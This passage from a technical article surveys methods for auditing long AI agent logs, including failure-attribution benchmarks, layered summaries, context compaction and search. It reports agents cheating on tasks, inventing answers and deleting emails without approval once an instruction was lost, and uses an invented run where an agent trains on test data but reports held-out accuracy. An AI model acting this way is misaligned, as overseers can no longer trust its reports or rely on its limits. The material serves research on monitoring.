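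*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar bottleneck in a system that filters steps before choosing one. The filter kept the right step in only 42.0% of 869 trajectories, though a random selection of the same size would have kept it in 14.2%. When the right step survived, the final judge chose it 45.5% of the time, compared with 29.6% for a judge without the filter. Shortlists seem to help the final judge, but the filter has to identify a cause before its consequences are visible.

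GPT-4.1 mini scored 14 out of 58 (24%) with direct reading, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o on the same logs. It seems unlikely that a small model from 2025 was five times better at this task, so the prompts probably account for part of the difference. If so, a gain of a few points with chunking is weak evidence that chunking helps, unless both methods use the same model and closely matched prompts.

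Step accuracy also needs a better comparison than random guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, propose comparing each method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On their own tests, which consist largely of customer-service agents that gave up, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. This is because an agent that stops too soon has made no step that rules out success, so the label goes by convention to the point where it gave up. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

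### Longer runs

Step-by-step reading loses its advantage on longer runs. The table shows how often five newer models named the right step in 200 runs from *LongRCA Bench*, averaging about 160 steps each.

| Model | Whole record | Step by step | Halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
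| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Most of these gaps amount to only a few runs. On the full set of 1,140 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.6% when reading the whole record, 5.3% when going step by step and 3.4% when halving. It also named the responsible agent correctly and got within five steps more often when it read the whole record. An auditor with a current model therefore has little reason to prefer either of the other two basic methods.

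Zhang, Feng and colleagues did much better with a method that goes back to the original text. It divides the run into segments and has the model summarize each one and flag suspicious steps. The final prompt contains the full text of those steps and the instructions that other agents gave just before them. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 7.6% to 24.1% on the full set, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17.0% to 30.0% on the 200 runs.

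Unlike plain chunked judging, this method puts evidence from distant parts of the run into one prompt. It is less clear how much the nominations help. Replacing the nominated steps and their supporting information with evenly spaced excerpts lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 22.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Judging spans on TRAIL

*TRAIL*, a benchmark from Patronus AI, tests whether a model can find every error in a run, rather than a single step as in Who&When. Its 148 traces contain 841 annotated errors, or almost six per trace. Some traces come from a team of agents answering questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, and the rest from a single agent fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. Four annotators experienced in debugging went through each trace span by span, and reviewers later changed 5% to 6% of the spans they checked.

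The SWE-bench traces average 33 spans and about 617,000 tokens, close to the length of the invented run. Each span therefore averages about 19,000 tokens, similar to the chunks above. A logged model call normally includes the prompt the model received, so a span can contain much of the agent's earlier history. Judging a span in isolation then leaves out less context than judging an isolated piece of a log.

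The models of spring 2025 did poorly when they read whole traces. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a localization score of 0.546 on GAIA and 0.238 on SWE-bench. Localization scores tended to be lower on longer inputs (correlation −0.38). In *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores, 0.657 and 0.250, with a system that first plans which spans to examine. They used a model from their employer, FutureAGI, which sells such tools, so the gain may not come from the method alone.

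Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report a far larger gain from judging spans separately. Their framework asks GPT-5.4 a fixed set of questions about each span, such as whether a model call followed its instructions or whether a tool call achieved its purpose. It also scores the agent as a whole on plan adherence, tool choice, wasted calls and completeness of the answer. The table compares this framework with GPT-5.4 reading each trace in one prompt.

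| Score | GAIA, whole trace | GAIA, framework | SWE-bench, whole trace | SWE-bench, framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Localization | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Location and type both right | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |
| Error types (F1) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |

Madvil and colleagues, who say they follow TRAIL's protocol, define the localization score as the share of predicted error spans that match an annotated one. This is precision, so missed errors don't lower it. A judge that flagged only one of the six errors in a trace would still score 1.0, so the 0.860 doesn't mean that the framework found 86% of the errors. Madvil and colleagues used this definition for both of their own GPT-5.4 tests, so those two scores are comparable even if the older published scores used a different formula.

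The F1 score for error types, which does penalize missed errors, rose much less. This suggests that GPT-5.4 often identified the kinds of error in a trace but couldn't locate the errors.

When judging whole traces, GPT-5.4 also scored lower than a judge that flagged every span would. Such a judge would score roughly 0.39 on GAIA and 0.19 on SWE-bench, because annotators found errors in about 39% and 19% of the spans. One possible reason is that a whole-trace judge has to report each location by copying a 16-character code from a very long input, while in span-by-span judging the software keeps track of which span it sent. Some of the gain from judging span by span may therefore come from recording locations more accurately, which an auditor could achieve more cheaply by numbering the spans.

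The framework also uses many calls with specific questions and can include neighboring spans, while the whole-trace judge gets one open-ended prompt. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference helped. On the other hand, Madvil and colleagues had to drop 6.0% of GAIA traces and 22.6% of SWE-bench traces from the whole-trace test because they were too long, which probably made that test easier.

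A second model, which the paper doesn't name, translated the framework's findings into TRAIL's error types. Mistakes in that translation would affect the lower two rows of the table more than the first. The authors work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The mix of errors also favors judging spans separately. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of TRAIL's errors, and a judge can often spot these within a single span.

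*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) measures missed errors on TRAIL's GAIA traces. Its specialized judges located more than 83% of discrete errors, such as a wrong parameter. The planning judges could often detect a flaw in a plan but could not locate where it began.

### Faults in the labels

Madvil and colleagues also found mistakes in TRAIL's annotations. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments. In two of those steps, annotators blamed the tool call, and in the next two they blamed the model call that produced the arguments. A judge that consistently blamed the model call would lose points on the first two of these steps despite being right.

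In another trace, an agent made two different searches, simplifying the second by following the instructions in an error message, but an annotator accused it of wastefully repeating the same empty search. TRAIL also has separate labels for deviating from the goal and for not following instructions, and one span received both for the same behavior.

If such faults are common, even an excellent judge should disagree with the labels fairly often. That would make a localization score of 0.860 surprisingly high, which is another reason to replicate the result.

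### What each level of judging misses

One GAIA trace shows what judges can miss when they look only at single spans or only at the whole run. The agent had to find the airflow measurements of two devices in a YouTube video. It never found them and answered "1325, 1250" anyway. Annotators marked four problems, and the table shows which judgments, according to Madvil and colleagues, caught them.

| Problem | Judging single spans | Judging the whole run |
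| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches returned nothing relevant | missed | caught |
| The agent kept repeating failed actions | missed | caught |
| A tool call had invalid arguments | caught | missed |
| The final answer was invented | caught | caught |

A single unsuccessful search isn't an error, so a judge can see the first two problems only by considering many spans together. The invalid call is obvious from the call and its error message, but a judge can easily miss it when assessing the whole run.

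The printed trace makes the last row less convincing. The span judge gave the final answer 2 out of 5 for reasoning, which counts as catching the invented numbers. But its written explanation is favorable, with the comment that the answer "correctly represents the CFM values" (cubic feet per minute, the unit of airflow). The judge was given only the last span, which doesn't show that the agent never found those values. The low score was right, but an auditor who read the explanation would probably have dismissed the flag.

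The framework's default rule fails a trace if any span fails, so a trace can fail over a trivial error as well as a false one. In one trace, the only fault was a missing formatting tag in one of 11 spans. Annotators gave the trace a perfect overall score, but the rule would fail it. Madvil and colleagues found 44 traces with annotated errors and an overall score of at least 3.5 out of 5. They suggest weighting errors by severity and by whether they affected the outcome. That requires knowing how later steps used the faulty output, which a judge of single spans usually can't see.

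Both kinds of judgment would probably miss the leak in the invented run. The span judges would miss it for the same reason as the chunk judges, and the four scores for the whole agent cover its planning, tool use and completeness, none of which was at fault. An auditor could add a question about whether training and test data overlapped, but the model answering it would need either the whole record or a shorter version that kept the row count from step 40.

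## Summarizing the record in layers

A model can summarize the record piece by piece, and a judge then reads the summaries. In the invented run, this can put step 40 and step 1,150 in the same prompt without the 555,000 tokens between them. Unlike chunked judging, summarizing gives one judge material from the whole run, but that judge cannot see anything the summaries left out.

### Three procedures

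Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, describe two ways to summarize a text that is too long for one prompt. The first merges summaries upward:

1. Divide the text into chunks.
2. Have a model summarize each chunk on its own.
3. Join neighboring summaries into groups, and have the model write one summary of each group.
4. Repeat until a single summary is left.

The result is a layered summary. The alternative is to keep one running summary:

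1. Have a model summarize the first chunk.
2. Give it the summary so far and the next chunk, and have it update the summary.
3. Whenever the summary exceeds a set length, have the model compress it.
4. Continue to the end of the text.

With a running summary, the model that reads step 310 also has notes on the first 40 steps, so it can connect the two if those notes still include the data file. When summaries are merged upward, the model can make that connection only at the merging stage, from whatever the two summaries kept. But a running summary goes through many more rewrites, and each one can drop details from the start of the run.

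A third procedure stores every step at several lengths, such as near-complete text, a short paragraph, and a line or two. To judge step 310, the software builds a prompt from the longest version of that step, medium-length versions of its neighbors, and short versions of everything else. The longer versions remain available for later questions, but the judge still gets only the short versions of distant steps.

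### What a 400-to-1 reduction keeps

Suppose a model summarizes each of the invented run's 30 chunks in 1,000 tokens, then merges the 30 summaries into one of 1,500 tokens. The final summary is 1/400 the length of the run. The first layer of summaries has room for about 25 tokens per step, and the final summary has room for just over one.

If each layer independently keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, the detail survives both layers with probability 0.64. The probability that all three facts that reveal the leak survive is 0.64³, or about 0.26.

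The 0.8 is made up, and the three facts wouldn't have equal chances of surviving. Almost any summary of a research run would include the 91% score. If the score is certain to survive, the chance that all three do rises to 0.41. The row count's chance would probably be much lower than 0.8, because when a model summarizes the first 40 steps, nothing in them indicates that the number of rows in one file will matter 1,110 steps later.

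The main weakness of this approach is that the summarizer has to decide what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes the same point about agents that summarize their own work. They keep what seems important at the time, which may not be what they need later.

A running summary of the invented run would go through 30 versions. All 30 would have to include the row count, 23 the path at step 310, and only two the score. Even if each version kept each fact with probability 0.98, the final version would include all three with probability 0.33. Real losses are probably less regular, since a fact kept through several rewrites is likely to be kept in the next.

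For a run of this size, the auditor could skip the second layer. The 30 first-layer summaries total 30,000 tokens, which fit easily in one prompt, and using them directly would raise the chance of keeping all three facts from 26% to 51%. More layers are necessary only for much longer records. For example, a 40-million-token record from a thousand subagents would still be 2 million tokens long after one 20-to-1 reduction, and 100,000 after two.

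### Summaries written for a question

A general prompt such as "summarize this part of the run" tends to produce an account of what the agent tried and achieved. An auditor can instead ask for specifics, for example a list of every data file the agent read or wrote, with its row count and the source of its rows. The summary covering step 40 would then include the file's row count, and the summary covering step 310 would list the same file as training data.

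The drawback is that each new question requires another pass through the record. Somebody also has to think of the question, as with any checklist.

Putting several requests in one prompt may not work well either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether summaries of long sessions kept the user's standing instructions, such as not to delete emails without permission. Telling the summarizer to look for such instructions helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chat, the hardest of three settings. A separate extractor that only had to collect instructions kept 90.3%. So an auditor would probably do better to extract data files, settings and results separately than to ask for all of them in a general summary.

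Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude using summaries that have a stated purpose. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system, which covers sessions in which Claude operates a computer for a user. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and often only the pattern across many interactions shows which.

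The first layer summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. The second layer puts hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a single prompt. The model then reports what kinds of use they contain and what harm could result, and cites representative interactions so a person can check the report. The prompts define levels of harm with examples, but also include an instruction to flag clearly harmful use that matches none of them. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives in this way, although the instructions did not explicitly cover them.

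Anthropic staff compared first-layer summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor faults. A summary that omits a row count can still be complete enough for judging harm.

Sumers and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the second layer, although they call its summaries highly reliable in practice. Reviewers went back to the original interactions when they agreed that a summary pointed to a violation. This would expose false alarms, but it provides little information about harmful users whose summaries looked innocent.

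### Omission and invention

Chang and colleagues did the first careful study of these methods when GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens. They had it summarize 100 newly published books, averaging 190,000 tokens each, once by merging and once by updating a running summary. Annotators marked every passage in the summaries that confused them. They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones, which were more detailed. The most common error in both was an omission, such as a character who appears without explanation.

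However, the annotators read only the summaries, so they could notice a gap in the account but not a false statement that fit it or an omission that left no gap. For example, a summary of the invented run would still seem complete if it never mentioned the mixed data file.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, point out that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented claims, because each layer is written as if the text below it were true. Their method carries passages from the original upward along with the summaries, so that the model can check the summaries against them when it merges. They tested this with Llama 3.1 on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, and checked the claims in the summaries of one novel against the source by hand.

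| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging with source passages alongside | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging source passages only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The figures in the first two rows are consistent with summaries of only 22 claims each, which would make the improvement three claims. Carrying passages alongside also scored better in an automatic comparison with expert-written summaries across all the documents. With the larger Llama model, the score rose from 42.2 to 45.6 on novels and from 48.2 to 49.7 on court documents.

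Using original passages without summaries scored worst, partly because the output dwelt on side details such as casual dialogue. Those details weaken a plot summary, but an auditor may need them, so these scores may understate the value of original passages in an audit.

Newer models should invent less than Llama 3.1. Still, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that every model it tested, including GPT-4o, frequently made things up when summarizing books. Inventions were about as common in statements about central facts as in those about details. Summary sentences that matched none of the book's key facts were the least reliable. This is a problem for auditors, who often become suspicious because of an odd detail that fits nothing else.

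### The way back to the source

An auditor can check a summary much more easily if every entry includes a step number and a short quotation. In the invented run, an entry might cite step 40 and quote "wrote all_rows.csv, 12,000 rows". A program can confirm that those words occur in step 40, and the auditor can read the full step, which is about 500 tokens long. When the model merges summaries, it should copy the step numbers into the merged summary, or the references will lead only to other summaries.

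This makes invented evidence easy to catch. It doesn't stop a model from misreading a passage it quotes correctly, and it doesn't help anyone find a step that the summaries omit.

Models can also cite the wrong place. Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing passages to pass up to the next layer, and relying on the model's own citations worked worst, which they attribute to the difficulty of producing accurate citations. A current model should cite more accurately, and a program can check its quotations using almost no compute.

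### Detail that fades with distance

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, a 2025 paper from Amazon, keep less text the further a step is from the one under examination. Their system, ECHO, uses four layers:

- steps next to the one under examination appear in full;
- steps two or three away appear as key decisions, of up to 50 words;
- steps four to six away appear as brief summaries, of up to 20 words;
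- all other steps appear as milestones, of up to 15 words.

ECHO makes these extracts without a language model. It searches each step for patterns such as "therefore" or "I conclude" and copies the words that follow. If it finds none, it takes the start of the text. This takes little compute but is crude. The published patterns stop at the first period, so the milestone layer would keep only "all_rows" from "Created all_rows.csv with 12,000 rows."

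Three model judges, drawn from six roles such as "conservative" and "skeptical", then examine the extracts and vote, and more confident votes count for more. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, ECHO identified the right agent in about 68% of cases and the right step in 27% to 29% on the Who&When logs of failed agent teams. The best of the basic reading methods in the same comparison reached 58% for agents and 27% for steps. The token counts listed for those methods exactly match those in the original Who&When study, so their scores probably come from GPT-4o. Part of ECHO's advantage may therefore come from the newer model.

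A better test adds the layers while keeping the rest of the system the same. On the logs from the hand-designed team, replacing a window of one step on either side with the four layers raised accuracy at identifying the responsible agent from 28.6% to 44.7%. Accuracy at identifying the step that went wrong rose only from 15.1% to 17.0%, which could easily be chance. Wider context seems to help a judge decide which agent was responsible, but a 15-word extract may contain too little detail to show which step went wrong.

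Having a language model write the extracts gave 75.0% for agents and 43.8% for steps, but used three times as many tokens. Banerjee and colleagues tried this only on a small sample of shorter logs, so these figures can't be compared fairly with the main result.

### TrajDebug

*TRAJDEBUG*, from August 2026, also keeps less detail for more distant steps, but a language model writes the shorter versions. Each step has a high-detail version of up to 3,000 characters, a medium one of up to 1,200 and a low-detail one of up to 600. The prompt tells the model to cut filler first and to copy numbers, names, file paths, error messages and constraints exactly, which makes a row count more likely to survive.

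It is also a much smaller reduction than 400 to 1. A step in the invented run has about 2,000 characters, so the high-detail version need not cut anything. The low-detail versions of all 1,200 steps would total at most about 180,000 tokens. But judging every step against low-detail versions of all the earlier ones would take up to 108 million tokens, or about $860 with Claude Fable 5.2.

The system looks for the critical error in three stages. First, a model examines each step together with the task and the condensed history. To flag an error, it must quote word for word both the agent's mistaken statement or action and the text it contradicts, such as an instruction or earlier output. The system discards any flag without both quotations.

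The leak in the invented run does not fit this rule neatly, because the claim of held-out accuracy at step 1,150 contradicts steps 40 and 310 taken together but neither one alone.

In the second stage, the system groups flags that concern the same contradiction and assigns each group one of four states. The state depends on whether the agent later corrected the error and whether the error affected the end of the run. An error counts as affecting the end of the run if it involved an irreversible action, a false belief that shaped the final result, or a correction that took more than half of the run.

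| State | Corrected? | Mark on the end of the run? | Kept as a candidate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean resolution | Yes | No | No |
| Costly resolution | Yes | Yes, in lost time | Yes |
| Manifest active | No | Yes | Yes |
| Latent active | No | No | No |

In the third stage, a model chooses the critical error from the remaining candidates.

One example is a 49-step conversation in which an airline agent helps a customer change a booking. The system found nine errors and kept four. The earliest was a wrong refund calculation at step 13, but the model chose step 25, where the agent offered to upgrade only one of two flights even though the airline required the same cabin class for both. The later payment failures all happened because the agent tried to carry out that offer. Human annotators had also chosen step 25.

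This sorting matters because most errors in a failed run aren't the cause of the failure. In 50 failed runs, three annotators agreed on 381 local errors, or about 7.6 per run. Fifty of these were critical. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 (62%), while 104 (31%) persisted to the end and 22 (7%) went uncorrected but had no effect. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong and an error counted only if all three had marked it.

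With the open model Qwen3-235B, the system identified the exact critical step in 34.1% of cases, averaged over seven datasets. The same model scored 25.7% with a single direct prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, scored 31.3% with a direct prompt, so switching models without using the system gave most of the same improvement.

Every method became less accurate as runs got longer. The direct prompts and competing systems scored 35% to 50% on the shortest runs and below 15% on the longest. TrajDebug scored just over 20% on the longest runs. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, TrajDebug found the critical step in 21 of 86 cases, compared with 15 for a direct prompt to the same model.

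### Do the summaries deserve the credit?

TrajDebug tests which parts of its system matter by removing them. The table shows how often each version identified the exact step in customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, and in the longer coding runs.

| Version | Customer service | Coding | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 52.8% | 24.4% | 38.6% |
| Truncated text instead of the three levels | 20.0% | 15.1% | 17.6% |
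| No rule requiring quoted evidence | 46.3% | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| No error states | 46.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| None of these components | 42.8% | 17.4% | 30.1% |

The fall from 38.6% to 17.6% is weaker evidence for summaries than it appears, because truncation alone can't explain a score as low as 17.6%. The version with no components scored 30.1%, and its results are identical to those of the direct prompt, which also used truncated text. The more likely reason for the low score is that the later stages handle truncated text badly, perhaps because they need quotations from passages that the truncation removed.

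Most of the drop also came from the shorter customer-service runs, where one would expect compression to matter less. The experiment shows that this system needs its summaries. None of the five versions gave the model the complete text, so the experiment didn't compare using summaries with reading everything.

When the team added the diagnoses to the agent's instructions and reran the failed tasks, the overall success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Diagnoses from a direct prompt raised it to 87.3%, so better localization improved repairs only slightly.

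### What agents lose through compaction

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction, an agent's running summary of its own work, usually removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and that what it keeps becomes less predictable as the context grows.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much summarizing the history hurts an agent's performance, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in three attempts out of three. Partway through each task, one of 12 models summarized the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and could take no more actions than the original run had taken from that point. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best summarizer. The tight limit on actions may have caused some of the failures.

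Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol list the facts the agent needed to continue, about 28 per task, and look for each one in the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of them, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. If each layer of a layered summary preserved facts at that rate, independently, the probability of keeping all three facts about the leak would be 0.33 after one layer and 0.11 after two. The real probabilities would probably be lower, because nobody continuing the run at step 41 would have listed the row count as necessary.

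Distortions are rarer than omissions but can mislead an auditor more. A common distortion was presenting an unresolved guess as a settled conclusion, which happened in 56.7% of the runs that failed early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions.

An agent is unlikely to notice such a change. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, the agent can't tell a plan it wrote from a fact the environment established. Most of the 29 compaction prompts the paper surveys call for decisions and next steps, so the summaries mix plans with facts. The paper proposes splitting the summary into entries and deleting those with no basis in the recorded outputs or the previous summary.

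Losing information in compaction does less harm when the information also exists elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' web-search tasks, where findings existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when compaction happened a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it happened three quarters of the way through. In coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% with the same change in timing, because the agent's finished edits were still in the files.

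Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found something similar in longer tasks, including reproducing research papers and training small models. Compacting more often made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But when agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, the summaries lost the rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep constraints.

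Part of that rise may reflect which models were still running. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, so the average would climb if the later summaries came mostly from models that drop more rules. The lost rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 19% of the users' instructions. The summaries lost only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover what it was building by looking at its own files, but an instruction not to touch the test set may exist only in the conversation.

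Wang and colleagues' results on standing instructions are worse. The methods they tested, mostly using small or open models, kept 17% of the instructions on average. Retention was about 90% for some sessions of 10,000 tokens and declined as sessions grew to 100,000, although the summaries stayed about the same length. In one experiment, an agent was instructed not to delete emails without approval. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction but disobeyed in 30 afterward. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

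### When the log holds only the compacted text

Suppose the agent in the invented run compacted its context at step 1,000, and the logging software kept only the final context. The auditor would have a summary of the first 1,000 steps and the full text of the last 200. The log would contain the 91% score and perhaps the name of the training file, but probably not the row count. The auditor can count the rows if the data file still exists. Otherwise, even a perfect reader couldn't establish the leak from the log.

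The surviving summary may also contain a line such as "held-out split verified". The agent might have run that check, planned to run it or made it up. *Beyond Compaction* notes that errors in a compacted context can't be detected from that context alone, so an auditor should treat such a line as a claim by the agent, like a sentence in its final report. The auditor also needs the original instructions, since the later text may no longer contain the rule the agent broke.

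Saving the full text before each compaction avoids this. Salle and colleagues tried this to help agents, writing the old context to a file and telling the agent where to find it. It didn't improve the agents' scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But an auditor can use such a file without the agent knowing about it, which avoids this drop.

When the originals are available, the compaction summaries are also useful evidence. An auditor can compare each summary with the text it replaced, much as Chen and colleagues did, and look for guesses restated as facts and rules left out. Each mismatch is an error or omission in the information the agent used from that step onward.

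## Searching the record instead of reading it

Instead of relying on summaries, an auditor can use retrieval, which means starting from a question and reading the original text of whichever parts of the record seem relevant to it. The row count at step 40 is still in the record, but the auditor will see it only if a query leads to it.

### Keyword search

The simplest search looks for an exact string or a pattern, such as any name ending in ".csv". It takes very little computation, even on a record of many millions of tokens, and it finds every match.

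If too many steps match, a ranking formula can sort them. BM25, a widely used one, favors passages that contain more of the query's words and gives rare words more weight. In a common version, a word that occurs in n of N passages has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

In the invented run of 1,200 steps, a file name that occurs in three steps would have a weight of 5.8, and the word "test" would have a weight of 0.7 if it occurred in half the steps.

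Suppose the file from step 40, all_rows.csv, holds 10,000 training rows and 2,000 test rows. An auditor who sees that filename in the configuration at step 310 can search for it and go straight to step 40, where the output shows a count of 12,000 rows. That is 2,000 more than the training set has, so the auditor finds the leak after reading only a few steps.

This works only if the file kept the same name or the record links its old and new names. If the agent copied the file to train_v2.csv at step 200, a search for the new name finds the copy command, which contains the old name, and a search for the old name leads to step 40. But if a script built the new name from a prefix and a version number, the full name might not appear anywhere before step 310, and searching for it would not lead back to step 40.

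The auditor also has to think to ask where the training file came from. An auditor who distrusts the evaluation code will search for the evaluation script's name, and the results may not mention all_rows.csv.

### Search by embeddings

An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A search then has four steps:

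1. Cut the record into passages and compute a vector d for each.
2. Compute a vector q for the question.
3. Score each passage by its cosine similarity to the question, sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).
4. Read the k passages with the highest scores.

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the score depend only on the angle between them. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

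A search for "held-out accuracy" can therefore find a passage about "performance on unseen examples", which a keyword search would miss. This should help with the kind of wording mismatch that *NoLiMa* tests. In the invented run, though, the question "did the agent train on test data?" is closest in meaning to passages that discuss the subject, such as a plan to keep the two sets apart. The output of step 40 is only a file name and a number, so it would probably rank below dozens of such passages.

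Embedding search is also unreliable for finding one log line among many near-identical ones. An embedding model represents "wrote all_rows.csv, 12,000 rows" and "wrote clean_rows.csv, 10,000 rows" almost identically, even though the auditor needs to tell them apart. If the log had 300 such lines with nearly tied scores, a search that returned 20 of them would include the right one about 7% of the time.

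Keyword search is therefore better for file names, error codes and other fixed strings, while embeddings are better for ideas that an agent could have phrased in many ways. The links between code, configurations and logs are mostly fixed strings.

### An agent that searches and opens files

A language model can also run the searches itself. It writes a query, opens some of the results, and bases the next query on what it reads, until it stops searching and answers.

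For the invented run, the agent could start by searching the logs for the 91% in the report. The matching log line contains the name of a saved model. Searching for that model leads to the configuration at step 310, and searching for all_rows.csv, which appears in the configuration, leads to step 40. Each query uses a name that the previous one turned up, so the agent doesn't need to suspect a leak at the start, but it does need to keep going through several steps where everything looks fine.

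### A program that loops over the record

The fourth procedure uses code to go through the record and calls a model on the selected parts. For the invented run, the program could look like this:

```
written = {}        # file name -> (step number, row count)

for step in record:
    if ".csv" in step.text:
        files = ask_model("List the data files this step writes, "
                          "with row counts, and any it trains on.",
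                          step.text)
        for f in files.written:
            written[f.name] = (step.number, f.rows)
        for f in files.trained_on:
            print(step.number, f.name, written.get(f.name))
```

At step 40, the program stores the name all_rows.csv with its row count. At step 310, it looks up the name and prints that the agent trained on a 12,000-row file written at step 40. The model reads only one step at a time, and ordinary code connects the two steps, which are 270 steps apart. Because the program processes the steps in order, a clean file saved later under the same name wouldn't hide the leak.

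The third line of code saves money by skipping steps that don't mention a ".csv" file, but it would also miss a data file in any other format. Without that line, the model would read all 600,000 tokens, as in chunked judging, but it would return facts for the program to combine instead of verdicts.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, turned this procedure into a general method in which the model writes the program itself. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the main model little more than the question and the input's length. The main model then works in a loop:

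1. It writes code that searches, cuts up or transforms the input. The code can call a model on any piece, including inside a loop.
2. The software runs the code and keeps the results as variables.
3. The main model gets back a shortened version of whatever the code printed, and writes more code.
4. When the main model marks an answer as final, the software returns it.

The main model's own context therefore stays short, however long the input is.

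Zhang and colleagues tested this on four tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, each of which requires combining several documents from a set of 1,000 totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. The third task uses 50 counting questions from Oolong, each with 131,000 tokens of input. They wrote the fourth, Oolong-Pairs, which has 20 questions that ask for every pair of users who meet some condition, with 32,000 tokens of input.

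The table gives scores out of 100, and average costs where the paper reports them. GPT-5 was the main model, and GPT-5-mini handled the calls on pieces of the input. OpenCode is a coding agent that can search files.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Oolong | Oolong-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole input in one prompt | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Coding agent with BM25 search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
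| Agent that compacts as it reads | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input stored in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no calls on pieces | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive method | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The method works on inputs far too long for one prompt. On BrowseComp-Plus, it also cost less than having GPT-5-mini read every document, which Zhang and colleagues estimate would cost $1.50 to $2.75 for the input alone.

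The recursive method's advantage over reading is less certain when the input fits in the context window. GPT-5 accepted only 272,000 tokens, so its low single-prompt scores in the first two columns are partly or wholly due to inputs that were too long. The Oolong inputs did fit, and the gain there from 44.0 to 56.0 equals six questions out of 50, at three times the cost. In a separate test with inputs from about 8,000 to 1 million tokens, the recursive method consistently did better than GPT-5 alone on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

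The answers in Oolong-Pairs are very long lists, which explains the large gain more simply than better reading does. In one example, the program assembled 10,731 pairs, which a model would struggle to write out itself. An auditor looking for the step that wrote another step's training file needs only one pair. Still, the task resembles an audit because the model has to interpret individual lines before they can be matched, and code does the matching well.

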